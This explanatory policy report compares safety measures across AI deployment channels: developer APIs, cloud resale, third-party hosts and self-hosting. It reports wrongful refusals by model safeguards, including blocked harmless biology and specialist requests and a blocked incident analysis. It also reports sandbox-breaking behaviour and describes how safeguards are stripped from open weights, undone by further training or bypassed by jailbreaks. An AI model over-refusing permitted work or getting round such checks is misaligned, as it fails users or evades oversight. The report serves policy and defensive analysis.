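# Safety rules and subsidies that treat self-hosted and API-served AI models differently

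## How AI models are supplied and what equal treatment could mean

A developer can run a large language model or similar AI system on its own machines and sell access over the internet, another company can run a copy, or users can download the model and run it themselves. Many government safety obligations, testing programs, taxes, subsidies and export rules for AI apply to some of these routes but not to others that supply much the same capability. Such a rule is one-sided. It may have a good reason, since the routes differ in what anyone can monitor or undo, but it may also do little more than push users and developers toward whichever route it doesn't cover.

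Training a model produces a file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, as OpenAI does with its flagship GPT models and Anthropic with Claude. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the strongest of these now come mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). A deployment channel is the route by which either kind of model reaches a user.

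### The four channels

The most familiar channel is the developer's own service. This can be an app such as ChatGPT or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's machines and get an answer back. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) calls this first-party inference, where "inference" means running a trained model. The developer of a closed model holds the weights and receives every request, so it can retrain the model, add a filter, ban a customer or shut the model off. Developers of open-weight models also run such services, but they control only their own copy of the model.

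Closed models also reach customers through the large cloud providers. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own platform, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). The cloud provider runs the model under a contract with the developer and has a working copy of the weights on its machines, but the customer never gets one. Requests go to the cloud provider, and how much of them the developer sees depends on the contract. The developer still decides which versions exist and can end the arrangement, and the cloud provider can drop the model from its catalog.

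Nobody needs such a contract to host an open-weight model. Any firm with enough GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, can download the weights and sell access over an API. Together AI, Fireworks, Groq and Cerebras all sell access this way. A third-party host has a full copy of the weights, sees its customers' requests and can alter the model, for instance by storing the weights at lower precision to save money. The developer sees none of this traffic. It can take down its download page, but copies elsewhere will keep working. A host can stop its own service, but its customers can then buy access to the same model from a competitor.

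An open-weight model's performance can depend heavily on its host. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent identical test questions to competing hosts of six open-weight models. One host's copy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did about as well as the others on knowledge questions but failed badly on problems requiring several steps of reasoning. The precision that hosts advertised did not reliably separate good copies from bad ones.

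The fourth channel is self-hosting, on machines the user owns or rents. The user holds the weights, is normally the only one to see the requests, and can train the model further, including to stop it from refusing harmful requests. A company that rents out the machines knows its customer and can end the lease, but it does not ordinarily look at what the customer runs. The largest open-weight models need a rack of expensive chips, while smaller ones run on a good home computer. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models of that smaller size trailed the best systems by a year or less.

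Users who host a model themselves send no data back to a provider, and no provider can change or retire their model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, lists both among the attractions of self-hosting in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The security team at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, benefited from self-hosting in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the company's systems. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, safeguards on the leading closed models blocked the team's requests for help in analyzing the attack, and the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. But this independence from providers also worries AISI, because a developer that has published a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor use, ban users or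 withdraw the model.

| Channel | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API, closed model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Closed model resold through a cloud | Developer, with a working copy at the cloud | Cloud; the developer as far as the contract allows | Developer | Developer; the cloud for its own customers |
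| Open-weight model on a third-party host | Host, and anyone who downloads them | Host | Host, for its own copy | Nobody everywhere; the host for its own customers |
| Self-hosting of an open-weight model | User, and anyone who downloads them | User | User, for their own copy | Nobody but the user |

Discussions of "open versus closed" AI tend to overlook the third row, open-weight models on third-party hosts. These models are also API-served, because they run on a provider's machines and a company stands between the model and the user. Whether a model is open depends on who may have the weights, not on whose machines run it. Microsoft's Azure catalog, for example, lists OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sells under license, beside models from Meta and DeepSeek that anyone may download. A rule based on the weights treats these two kinds of model differently, although Microsoft could monitor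 both. If the rule is based on the service instead, it treats them alike but misses a copy of DeepSeek's model on a customer's own server. The White House based its distinction on weights in August 2026 when, according to unnamed sources in CNN's *Open vs. closed*, it left open models out of its voluntary pre-release review. The remaining combination, a closed model on the user's premises, exists only where a developer installs one there by special contract.

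Nobody knows how much use of open-weight models is self-hosted and how much goes through hosting providers. Nagle and Yue call a complete measurement nearly impossible because nobody collects usage data from models that run locally. Every usage figure for open-weight models therefore covers only hosted use.

### How close the channels are as substitutes

A rule that covers only one channel matters little if users wouldn't switch between channels. A third-party host and a self-hosting user can run identical weights, so the choice between those two depends on cost, privacy and effort. The choice between closed and open-weight models also depends on ability, because the best closed models are ahead. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, meaning the time since the best closed models first reached the best open-weight model's current score. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since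 January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was around three months. The gap in the May 2026 estimate was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking, the skill that most concerns safety regulators. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed, since open-weight models from most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The next test, of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American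 counterpart, supported that warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but still fell far short of the leading US models. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

The newest general estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, and 177 for Amazon's Ergo. A week or so earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, attributing it to tighter US chip controls and better defenses against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The article also gave scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for the best closed model on an index that had just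 changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. The lag can be short even when the gap in scores is wide, because it is counted from the day closed models reached the open model's score, and any leap they have made since does not lengthen it.

Tests can also understate or overstate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often use third-party hosts to run open-weight models so that their questions stay secret, and a badly run host would make a model look worse than it is.

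For much ordinary work, a lag of a few months makes no difference. In a study of API traffic in 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that programmers chose models near the top of the range, while translation and role-play ran on much weaker ones. A translation firm can treat the channels as close substitutes, but someone who wants the strongest available system for finding software flaws cannot, at least until open-weight models catch up.

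Prices are also set differently. A closed model has one seller, or a few bound by contract, and Demirer and colleagues found that its price was almost identical wherever it was sold. Open-weight models can have many competing sellers. In Nagle and Yue's example, two companies sold GPT-5 and 16 sold DeepSeek-V3. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, the number of recorded providers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly through firms that host open-weight models. This competition pushes prices toward the cost of computing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models were 87 percent cheaper than closed models with equal scores on standard tests.

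Hosts of the same model still differ. He et al. found the same weights offered at prices that differed by a factor of up to 8.8. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price had almost no relation to accuracy or availability. This matters for regulation because a host that sells near cost has little margin to pay for a safety measure, and customers who cannot judge accuracy from price are unlikely to be able to judge safety spending from it either.

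Lower prices alone did not win most users over to open models in 2025. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the text that passed through OpenRouter between May and September in Nagle and Yue's data, and *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of that marketplace, concludes that even drastic differences in cost do not fully shift demand. The shares have since reversed. In June 2026 the investor Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1 percent of the volume he could classify as open or closed. Better open models are a likely reason. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that generated Anthropic's revenue. However, OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most, and the marketplace handled just under 1 percent of all such traffic by Nagle and Yue's estimate, so the reversal is weak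 evidence about large firms with contracts and habits.

### Three meanings of equal treatment

A legislature that wants to treat the channels equally has to decide what to equalize. It can impose the same legal duty on everyone who runs a model. It can aim for the same cost of compliance, so that the rule adds the same amount to the price of a request in each channel. Or it can aim for the same residual risk, the expected harm that remains after each channel's safety measures are in place, and accept that the duties will be quite different.

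The same duty to log requests can cost a small operator far more per token than a large one. In a hypothetical example, a law requires whoever runs a model to store each request for a year and produce it for investigators who have a warrant, and storage, security and staff cost $20,000 a year at any volume. A host that handles ten trillion tokens a year (tokens are the word fragments used to meter text) would pay a fifth of a cent per million. A hospital that runs two billion tokens a year on its own server would pay $10 per million, which is 5,000 times as much as the host and eight times what OpenAI charged for text sent to GPT-5 in November 2025.

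Logging also gives different protection in the two channels. A host's log can expose a fraudster because someone other than the user holds it, whereas a fraudster who self-hosts keeps his own log and can delete it. If the law exempts small operators to even out the cost, it exempts him along with the hospital. If it aims at equal residual risk, it needs another measure for self-hosting, perhaps tests before the developer publishes the weights, which would impose a different duty and cost on a different party. As long as the channels differ in who sees the requests, a legislature can't achieve one kind of equality here without giving up another.

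### When unequal treatment is a distortion

A rule distorts the choice of channel when it causes users or developers to switch channels and no difference in harm between the channels justifies the switch. The rule causes a switch only if people would not have switched without it, so a customer who moves because a rival model has become cheaper or better does not count. Such moves may fully explain the growth of open-weight models on OpenRouter.

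The second half concerns harm, so unequal treatment is not automatically distorting. AISI holds that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. If that is right, a heavier duty on such releases will move some users to APIs, as intended, and it becomes distorting only when the burden exceeds the extra harm. A monitoring duty that applies only to hosted services will displace some users to self-hosting, where they escape the cost and nobody monitors them. An identical duty can also distort, as when the hospital gives up its server because of the logging bill and sends patient records to an API instead, which makes nobody safer.

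Experts disagree about whether self-hosted or API-served models do more harm, and the answer could change. The strongest closed models can do the most damage if misused, but their developers can watch for misuse and stop it. The best open-weight models are some months behind, and nobody can recall them once they are released. With a longer lag, a new open-weight model can add less harm and defenders have more time to prepare, so a rule that suits a nine-month lag may be too lax for a three-month lag.

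## Which safety measures each channel can carry and what they cost

Developers can apply the same testing and training-data filtering to open-weight and closed models before release, and much of that work remains effective whoever runs the model later. Monitoring and withdrawal cannot be the same for both, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said of open-weight models in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that "those safeguards are gone." He is largely right about the safeguards he was discussing, which stop a user from doing something with a model.

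Some safety costs are fixed regardless of how much people use the model, and these burden small operators most. Others rise with each request or customer.

| Measure | Developer | Third-party host | Self-hosting user | Once the user controls the weights | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Yes | Can test its own copy | Can test their own copy | Findings hold for the unmodified model | Fixed per model |
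| Filtering of training data | Yes | No | No | Survives in part | Fixed per model |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Can add or remove them | Can add or remove them | User can remove them | Fixed to train; wrongful refusals rise with use |
| Filters on requests and answers | On its own service | Yes | Only by choice | User can switch them off | Fixed to build; computing and wrongful blocks rise with use |
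| Identity checks and tiered access | On its own service | Yes, but refused customers can go elsewhere | No | Do not survive | Rise with number of customers |
| Logging | On its own service | Yes | Yes, but no outsider sees the log | Depends on the user's cooperation | Staff and security fixed; storage rises with use |
| Incident response | Can block, ban and retrain | Can block and ban on its own service | On their own machines | Developer can only warn or publish a fix | Mostly fixed |
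| Updates | For all its customers | For its own copy | By choice | Old version keeps working | Fixed per update |
| Withdrawal | From its own service | From its own service | From their own machines | Impossible | Lost sales and disrupted customers |

### Testing before release

A developer can test a model before release, and let outsiders test it, whether it will be self-hosted or served through an API. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, got access to OpenAI's newest flagship about three weeks before its launch in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions of the same model: some with every safeguard in place, one with the service's biology filters off, and one with no biological safeguards. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio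 reported this, and OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with every safeguard in place had refused these requests throughout.

The weakness in that early version mattered less in a closed model because the service also had filters. If OpenAI had published the weights, the filters would not have come with them. A test that is good enough for a hosted model can therefore be too weak for an open-weight one. The developer of an open-weight model has to test it without the filters and consider what a hostile user could turn it into.

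In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. In both fields, the resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level.

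OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a second test, which is whether the release would significantly increase what open models in general can do in biology. On most of the biology evaluations, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add marginally to open models' abilities in biology, and OpenAI released the models.

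This is a demanding test of the model, because few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's own training tools, but it is a weaker rule for deciding on release. If developers compare their models only with those already public, each can add a little risk and raise the baseline for the next. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a related complaint in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that OpenAI measured itself against a changing baseline, under its own framework and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. A test also covers only the attacks that exist when the developer runs it. If a better attack appears a year later, any developer can test again, but only the developer of a hosted model can then tighten its safeguards.

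In 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab published a fuller release procedure, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, alongside its open-weight model Inkling. The procedure separates the question of whether the model is safe from the question of whether the world is ready for it. On the first, the company tests for misuse and studies whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. On the second, it releases in stages, supports defenders, and commits to choosing the most open option its evidence supports at each step. Releasing in stages gives a developer a little of the control it would have over a hosted service, because it can hold back the next stage if it learns of a problem. But this is the company's account of its own conduct, and a competitor that skips these steps can publish sooner.

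So if the White House did leave open models out of its voluntary pre-release review, it can't have been because testing them is technically impossible. The difficulty is more about who pays. Testing has a fixed cost for each model, which a developer of closed models can recover from all its customers. The developer of an open-weight model has the same cost but earns nothing when a third-party host sells access to the model. Hosts may also need to do some testing themselves, since their copies vary in quality.

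### Filtering the training data

Most safeguards are meant to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge it already has. A developer can instead remove documents containing that knowledge from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter (weight) language models from scratch on data with and without material relevant to biological weapons.

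Their filter first ran a keyword search, which cleared more than 90 percent of documents. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labeled documents, could then examine the rest and restore the harmless ones to the training data. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keywords caught, about 8 percent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training, or about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

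The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard version of this test was easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't measurably decline.

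The filtering was also hard to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated text didn't give them the missing knowledge either. That matters for downstream modifiers, the companies and individuals who adapt a released model to their own purposes, because they could otherwise weaken its safeguards unintentionally.

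There are several reasons to be cautious about filtering. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which a small company could easily afford, and a government laboratory could spend far more. The models were small and, by design, not competitive with others of their size. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, helped with this, but no defense held when O'Brien and colleagues combined their attacks. They also trained models on deliberately false biology, which often increased the knowledge they were trying to suppress.

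The AI Security Institute's newer *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) is less encouraging about whether filtering lasts. It covers protein models, which are specialized systems that learn mainly from biological data. Filtering weakened the targeted ability in these models and left others mostly intact, but the effect did not necessarily survive further training. Protein models are much smaller than the leading language models, which makes them easier to modify. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why publishing weights is safe, but given this result, they would need to show that filtering makes publication safe for each kind of model.

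Filtering probably also suits some dangers better than others. A chatbot can do without most of virology, but hacking draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which many customers pay for. A developer could hardly remove one and keep the other.

Where filtering does work, it covers every channel, because hosts and users get the filtered model without having to do anything. It also doesn't make requests more expensive to answer. But legitimate specialists get a model that knows little about their field. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider of closed models could give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing material. A developer of an open-weight model that publishes such a database can't restrict it to trusted users.

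### Refusals and request filters

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who controls the weights can remove this and other safeguards built into the model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organization, says her team recently tested several open-weight models and found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost." She thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever build safeguards that resist tampering. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards were soon in circulation, by Özcan and colleagues' count.

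Trained refusals are still somewhat useful in an open-weight model, because many people use the model unmodified and a third-party host can keep the refusals in the copy it serves. They deter casual users far more than determined ones. Guerra also warns against treating hosted models as secure by comparison, because people get around their safeguards too.

Hosted services add a request filter, a separate program that reads users' messages and the model's answers and blocks anything that looks dangerous. The filter is usually a smaller AI model called a classifier. Anthropic has published results for two generations of its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also increased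 computation by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

The 2026 version added only about 1 percent to computation, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Anthropic had first tried a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it, which caught more attacks but required 50 percent more computation. It then added a first check that needs less computation. As the model writes, this "probe" looks for signs of harmful content in calculations the model is making anyway, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a check that needs more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the final system uses one-fortieth of the computation of the classifier Anthropic started from. An earlier version of the paper (2026) explains that the probe also improves accuracy because it tends to make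 different mistakes from a separate classifier.

A third-party host could use the same design, since it holds the weights and can read the model's internal calculations. If a host sells a million tokens for $1 and spends nearly all of that on computing, the 2025 filter would cost it about 24 cents, which is more than its margin, while the 2026 filter would cost about a cent. The real figures would depend on the model. A separate classifier costs the same to run whatever the size of the model it guards, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of running the small models that many hosts offer. Someone also has to build a probe for each model, which is a fixed cost. A developer could spare every host that cost by publishing a probe along with the weights.

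Self-hosting users can install the same filter, and a hospital or bank might well want one to control how its staff use the model. But whoever runs the machine can switch the filter off, so a legal duty to install one would mainly constrain people who had no plans to misuse the model.

### Wrongful blocks

Average refusal rates can hide how often models wrongly refuse specialists. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first filter wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of ordinary chemistry questions but 26 percent of expert-level ones. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes but needed more computation. Refusal rates also vary considerably between models from the same company. In a test in *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to process 76 percent of toxin sequences and 7 percent of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused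 slightly more of the toxin sequences (83 percent) but far more of the harmless ones (38 percent).

A developer can also accept more wrongful blocks on purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Fable's safeguards passed risky requests to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. In biology, however, the safeguards blocked almost everything at first, as Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" was passed to the weaker model. Anthropic reasoned that waiting for a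 more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The number of blocks then fell quickly. An update in August cut biology blocks by about 85 percent. With Fable 5.1 in September, programmers could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions from the hacking safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. By November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) was reporting a further drop with Fable 5.2, of 60 percent in hacking and 40 percent in biology. If these reductions compound, about a sixth of the original hacking blocks and a tenth of the biology blocks remain. This estimate is rough because Anthropic did not measure every step on the same products. Part of the drop came from a September rule change that let Fable users search for software flaws, which the filter had previously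 blocked.

Anthropic says that the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. If so, much of the early burden came from haste and inexperience, and a regulator who relied on the June figures would have greatly overestimated the burden of filtering. But professional biologists still can't use Fable for much of their research, however precise the filter becomes, because Anthropic blocks work that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

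### Identity checks and tiered access

Anthropic offers those biologists Mythos instead. Organizations apply through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program, and those that Anthropic accepts get the same underlying model with looser safeguards for their field. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users who want advanced capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both versions, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. So the extra burden on a Mythos customer is the application, which takes about as much work for a two-person laboratory as for a large one, and the risk of rejection. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organizations.

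Checks like these cover only what the provider has chosen to verify. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

A third-party host could verify its customers in the same way. But anyone it turns away can buy the same model from another host or download it, so the check protects the public only if every host applies it and the weights are not publicly available. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some models only to verified users, for approved purposes. Such a model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, and the developer would rely on every recipient to keep the weights secure.

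### Logging and data retention

Filters that judge one exchange at a time miss misuse spread over many exchanges. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of the same request, hoping that one gets through, and an extortion campaign may show up only as a pattern across accounts. Anthropic therefore keeps requests to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Automated systems search this record. Staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after the automated systems flag it, and a log that reviewers can't alter records each access.

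The retention rule changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose data Anthropic already kept. Organizations with agreements that nothing would be stored had to turn retention on before they could use the new models, and on Microsoft's cloud that meant setting up a separate subscription. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the policy on every cloud that sells the models, so customers couldn't avoid it by switching clouds. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, some professional testers chose not to run their private questions on Fable 5, so the rule also made the model harder for outsiders to evaluate.

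Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that a change in who held their data would require new contracts, notices to their own clients and internal audits. After talks with more than 100 customers, Anthropic decided to let customers hold the data themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyzes it there for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store, read, write and move the data, and these costs rise with use. The system was due to reach customers in stages from the fall of 2026, and in the meantime eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention. OpenAI introduced a similar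 policy in August, according to The Stack.

This arrangement separates holding the data from searching it, and self-hosting users could do the same. A hospital that runs an open-weight model could keep its own log and pay an outside firm to search it for misuse. But Anthropic can cut off a customer that disables the monitoring, whereas a self-hosting user who ends the contract with the outside firm still has the model. The measure can therefore be nearly the same in both channels for users who want to be monitored, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster who hosts a model himself.

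### Incident response, updates and withdrawal

A hosted service can also act on what its monitoring finds, including by banning accounts, which a self-hosted model doesn't have. CBS News reports that Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Repairs to safeguards can also be fast. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The cost of being able to respond this way is mostly fixed. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, partly by moving staff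 from other teams, and it was setting up a team to watch for reports of new bypasses around the clock. A small host could not afford this, but hosts could share such a team, or a developer could run one and send them its fixes.

The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, and hosts that care about their reputation will probably adopt it, but the developer can't make anyone else do so. A user who prefers the old version because of its flaw can keep it. For the same reason, the developer can't withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic could take Fable 5 away from every user in June and bring it back in July, but the developer of an open-weight model could at most persuade hosts to stop serving it. That would inconvenience the hosts' law-abiding customers and leave every private copy running.

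## How a one-sided rule changes users' choice of channel

Safety measures cost money and sometimes get in users' way, so a rule that requires them in one channel makes the other channels more attractive. The number of users who leave depends on what they would pay elsewhere, how much they use AI and what they value besides price. The worked examples begin with cost alone and use illustrative numbers.

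### The break-even volume

Suppose a company can buy a model's output through an API or run an equally good model itself. The API costs p dollars per million tokens. Self-hosting costs F dollars a month for machines and staff, however little the company uses them, plus c dollars per million tokens for running costs such as electricity. A company that uses q million tokens a month pays pq for the API, or F + cq to host the model itself. The two bills are equal at the break-even volume,

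q* = F / (p − c)

and self-hosting is cheaper above it. If p is $3, c is $0.50 and F is $20,000, then q* is 8,000 million tokens a month, and either option costs $24,000 at that volume. If the API costs no more than c, self-hosting never pays, whatever the volume.

If a rule for API providers adds $0.30 to their price, the break-even volume falls to $20,000 divided by $2.80, or about 7,143 million tokens. A duty that costs self-hosters $5,000 a month, perhaps for audits, raises F to $25,000 and the break-even volume to 10,000 million tokens.

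The extra $0.30 changes which option is cheapest only for companies that use between 7,143 and 8,000 million tokens a month. At 7,500 million, the API bill rises from $22,500 to $24,750, so self-hosting, at $23,750, would save the company $1,000 a month. A company that uses 2,000 million pays $600 more but stays with the API, because self-hosting would cost it $21,000. The effect of the rule therefore depends heavily on how many customers are in that range, which a regulator usually can't work out, though a provider could from its bills.

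A saving of $1,000 a month may not cover the cost of moving. If rewriting and testing the company's software costs $48,000, and the company wants to recover that within two years, the move adds $2,000 a month to F. With the rule in force, the break-even volume is then about 7,857 million, so the company, which uses 7,500 million, stays with the API.

A temporary rule can move some users to self-hosting for years, because repealing it doesn't recover what they spent on machines. Suppose $12,000 of the monthly $20,000 pays for machines the company has bought and can't resell. After a repeal, returning to the API saves the company only the other $8,000, so it returns only if it uses fewer than 3,200 million tokens a month.

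The formula also assumes that the machines stay busy. Eight billion tokens a month is about 3,100 a second, day and night. A company that does all its work in 50 office hours a week would need machines that can handle more than 10,000 a second, and they would sit idle most of the week. A hosting company avoids much of this waste by sharing its machines among customers who work different hours.

Finally, self-hosting and the API are rarely equally good. If a company thinks the API's model is worth v dollars more per million tokens, because it makes fewer mistakes or needs less upkeep, the break-even volume becomes F / (p − v − c). With v at $1, it rises from 8,000 to 13,333 million tokens. A hospital that would pay $1 more per million tokens to keep patient records in-house has a v of −$1 and a break-even volume of 5,714 million. Either preference changes the break-even volume far more than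 the $0.30 does. Safety rules can change v as well as p. A filter that wrongly blocks a chemist's questions, or a duty to store a bank's data, makes the API worth less to that customer even if its price stays the same.

### Adding a third-party host

Most users who want an open-weight model don't need to run it themselves. Suppose a third-party host sells one for $1 per million tokens with no fixed fee. A user who is happy with either model would choose the host over the $3 API at any volume, and self-hosting would be cheaper than the host only above 40 billion tokens a month.

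| Break-even volume for self-hosting, in million tokens a month | Compared with an API at $3 | Compared with a host at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Rule adds $0.30 per million tokens to every API-served model | 7,143 | 25,000 |
| Duty costs self-hosters $5,000 a month | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The same $0.30 lowers the first threshold by 11 percent and the second by 37.5 percent. The second falls more because the host's price is close to the cost of running the model. A charge per token therefore puts more pressure on users of cheap hosted models than on users of an expensive closed model.

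A rule that covers only closed models leaves the host's price unchanged, so it can push customers to the host rather than to self-hosting. Before the rule, a customer of the $3 API must have valued the closed model at least $2 more per million tokens than the host's model. After the rule, the difference has to be at least $2.30. Customers who fall between those two amounts will move to the host, and even the smallest can do so because they don't have to buy machines. This displacement is milder than a move to self-hosting because a host can still filter requests and ban accounts.

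The example probably overstates the savings from self-hosting. At the 87 percent discount that Demirer and colleagues estimated for open-weight models, an open-weight equivalent of a $3 closed model would cost about $0.39. That is less than the $0.50 running cost assumed here, so users with that running cost wouldn't save money by self-hosting. At such prices, the people who do self-host either have unusually low costs or want something a host can't provide.

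### When displacement defeats a rule

A rule can make API use safer and still increase total harm, if enough users leave for a more dangerous channel. Let h be the harm from a unit of API use before the rule, h′ the harm after it, and H the harm from the same use in the other channel. If a share s of use switches and the total stays the same, average harm goes from h to (1 − s)h′ + sH. Harm falls only if

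s < (h − h′) / (H − h′)

With h = 1, h′ = 0.5 and H = 3, the limit is 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 20 percent. Average harm falls from 1 to 0.75 if 10 percent of use switches, but rises to 1.25 if 30 percent does, even though harm from API use has halved.

Making the rule stricter raises the limit but usually leads more users to switch. Suppose a stricter version cuts h′ to 0.2 and a quarter of use switches. The limit is now almost 29 percent, so the rule still reduces harm, but only to 0.9, whereas the milder rule, with a tenth of use switching, reduced it to 0.75.

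The condition matters only if H is greater than h, and it may not be. An attacker who leaves a closed service escapes its monitoring but loses access to its stronger model. If current open-weight models can't do what he wants, H may be close to zero for him, and driving him off the API reduces harm. A new open-weight model released a few months later may be able to do it, which would raise H and change the rule's effect. Some users may also stop using AI instead of switching, which lowers harm but deprives the harmless ones of a useful tool.

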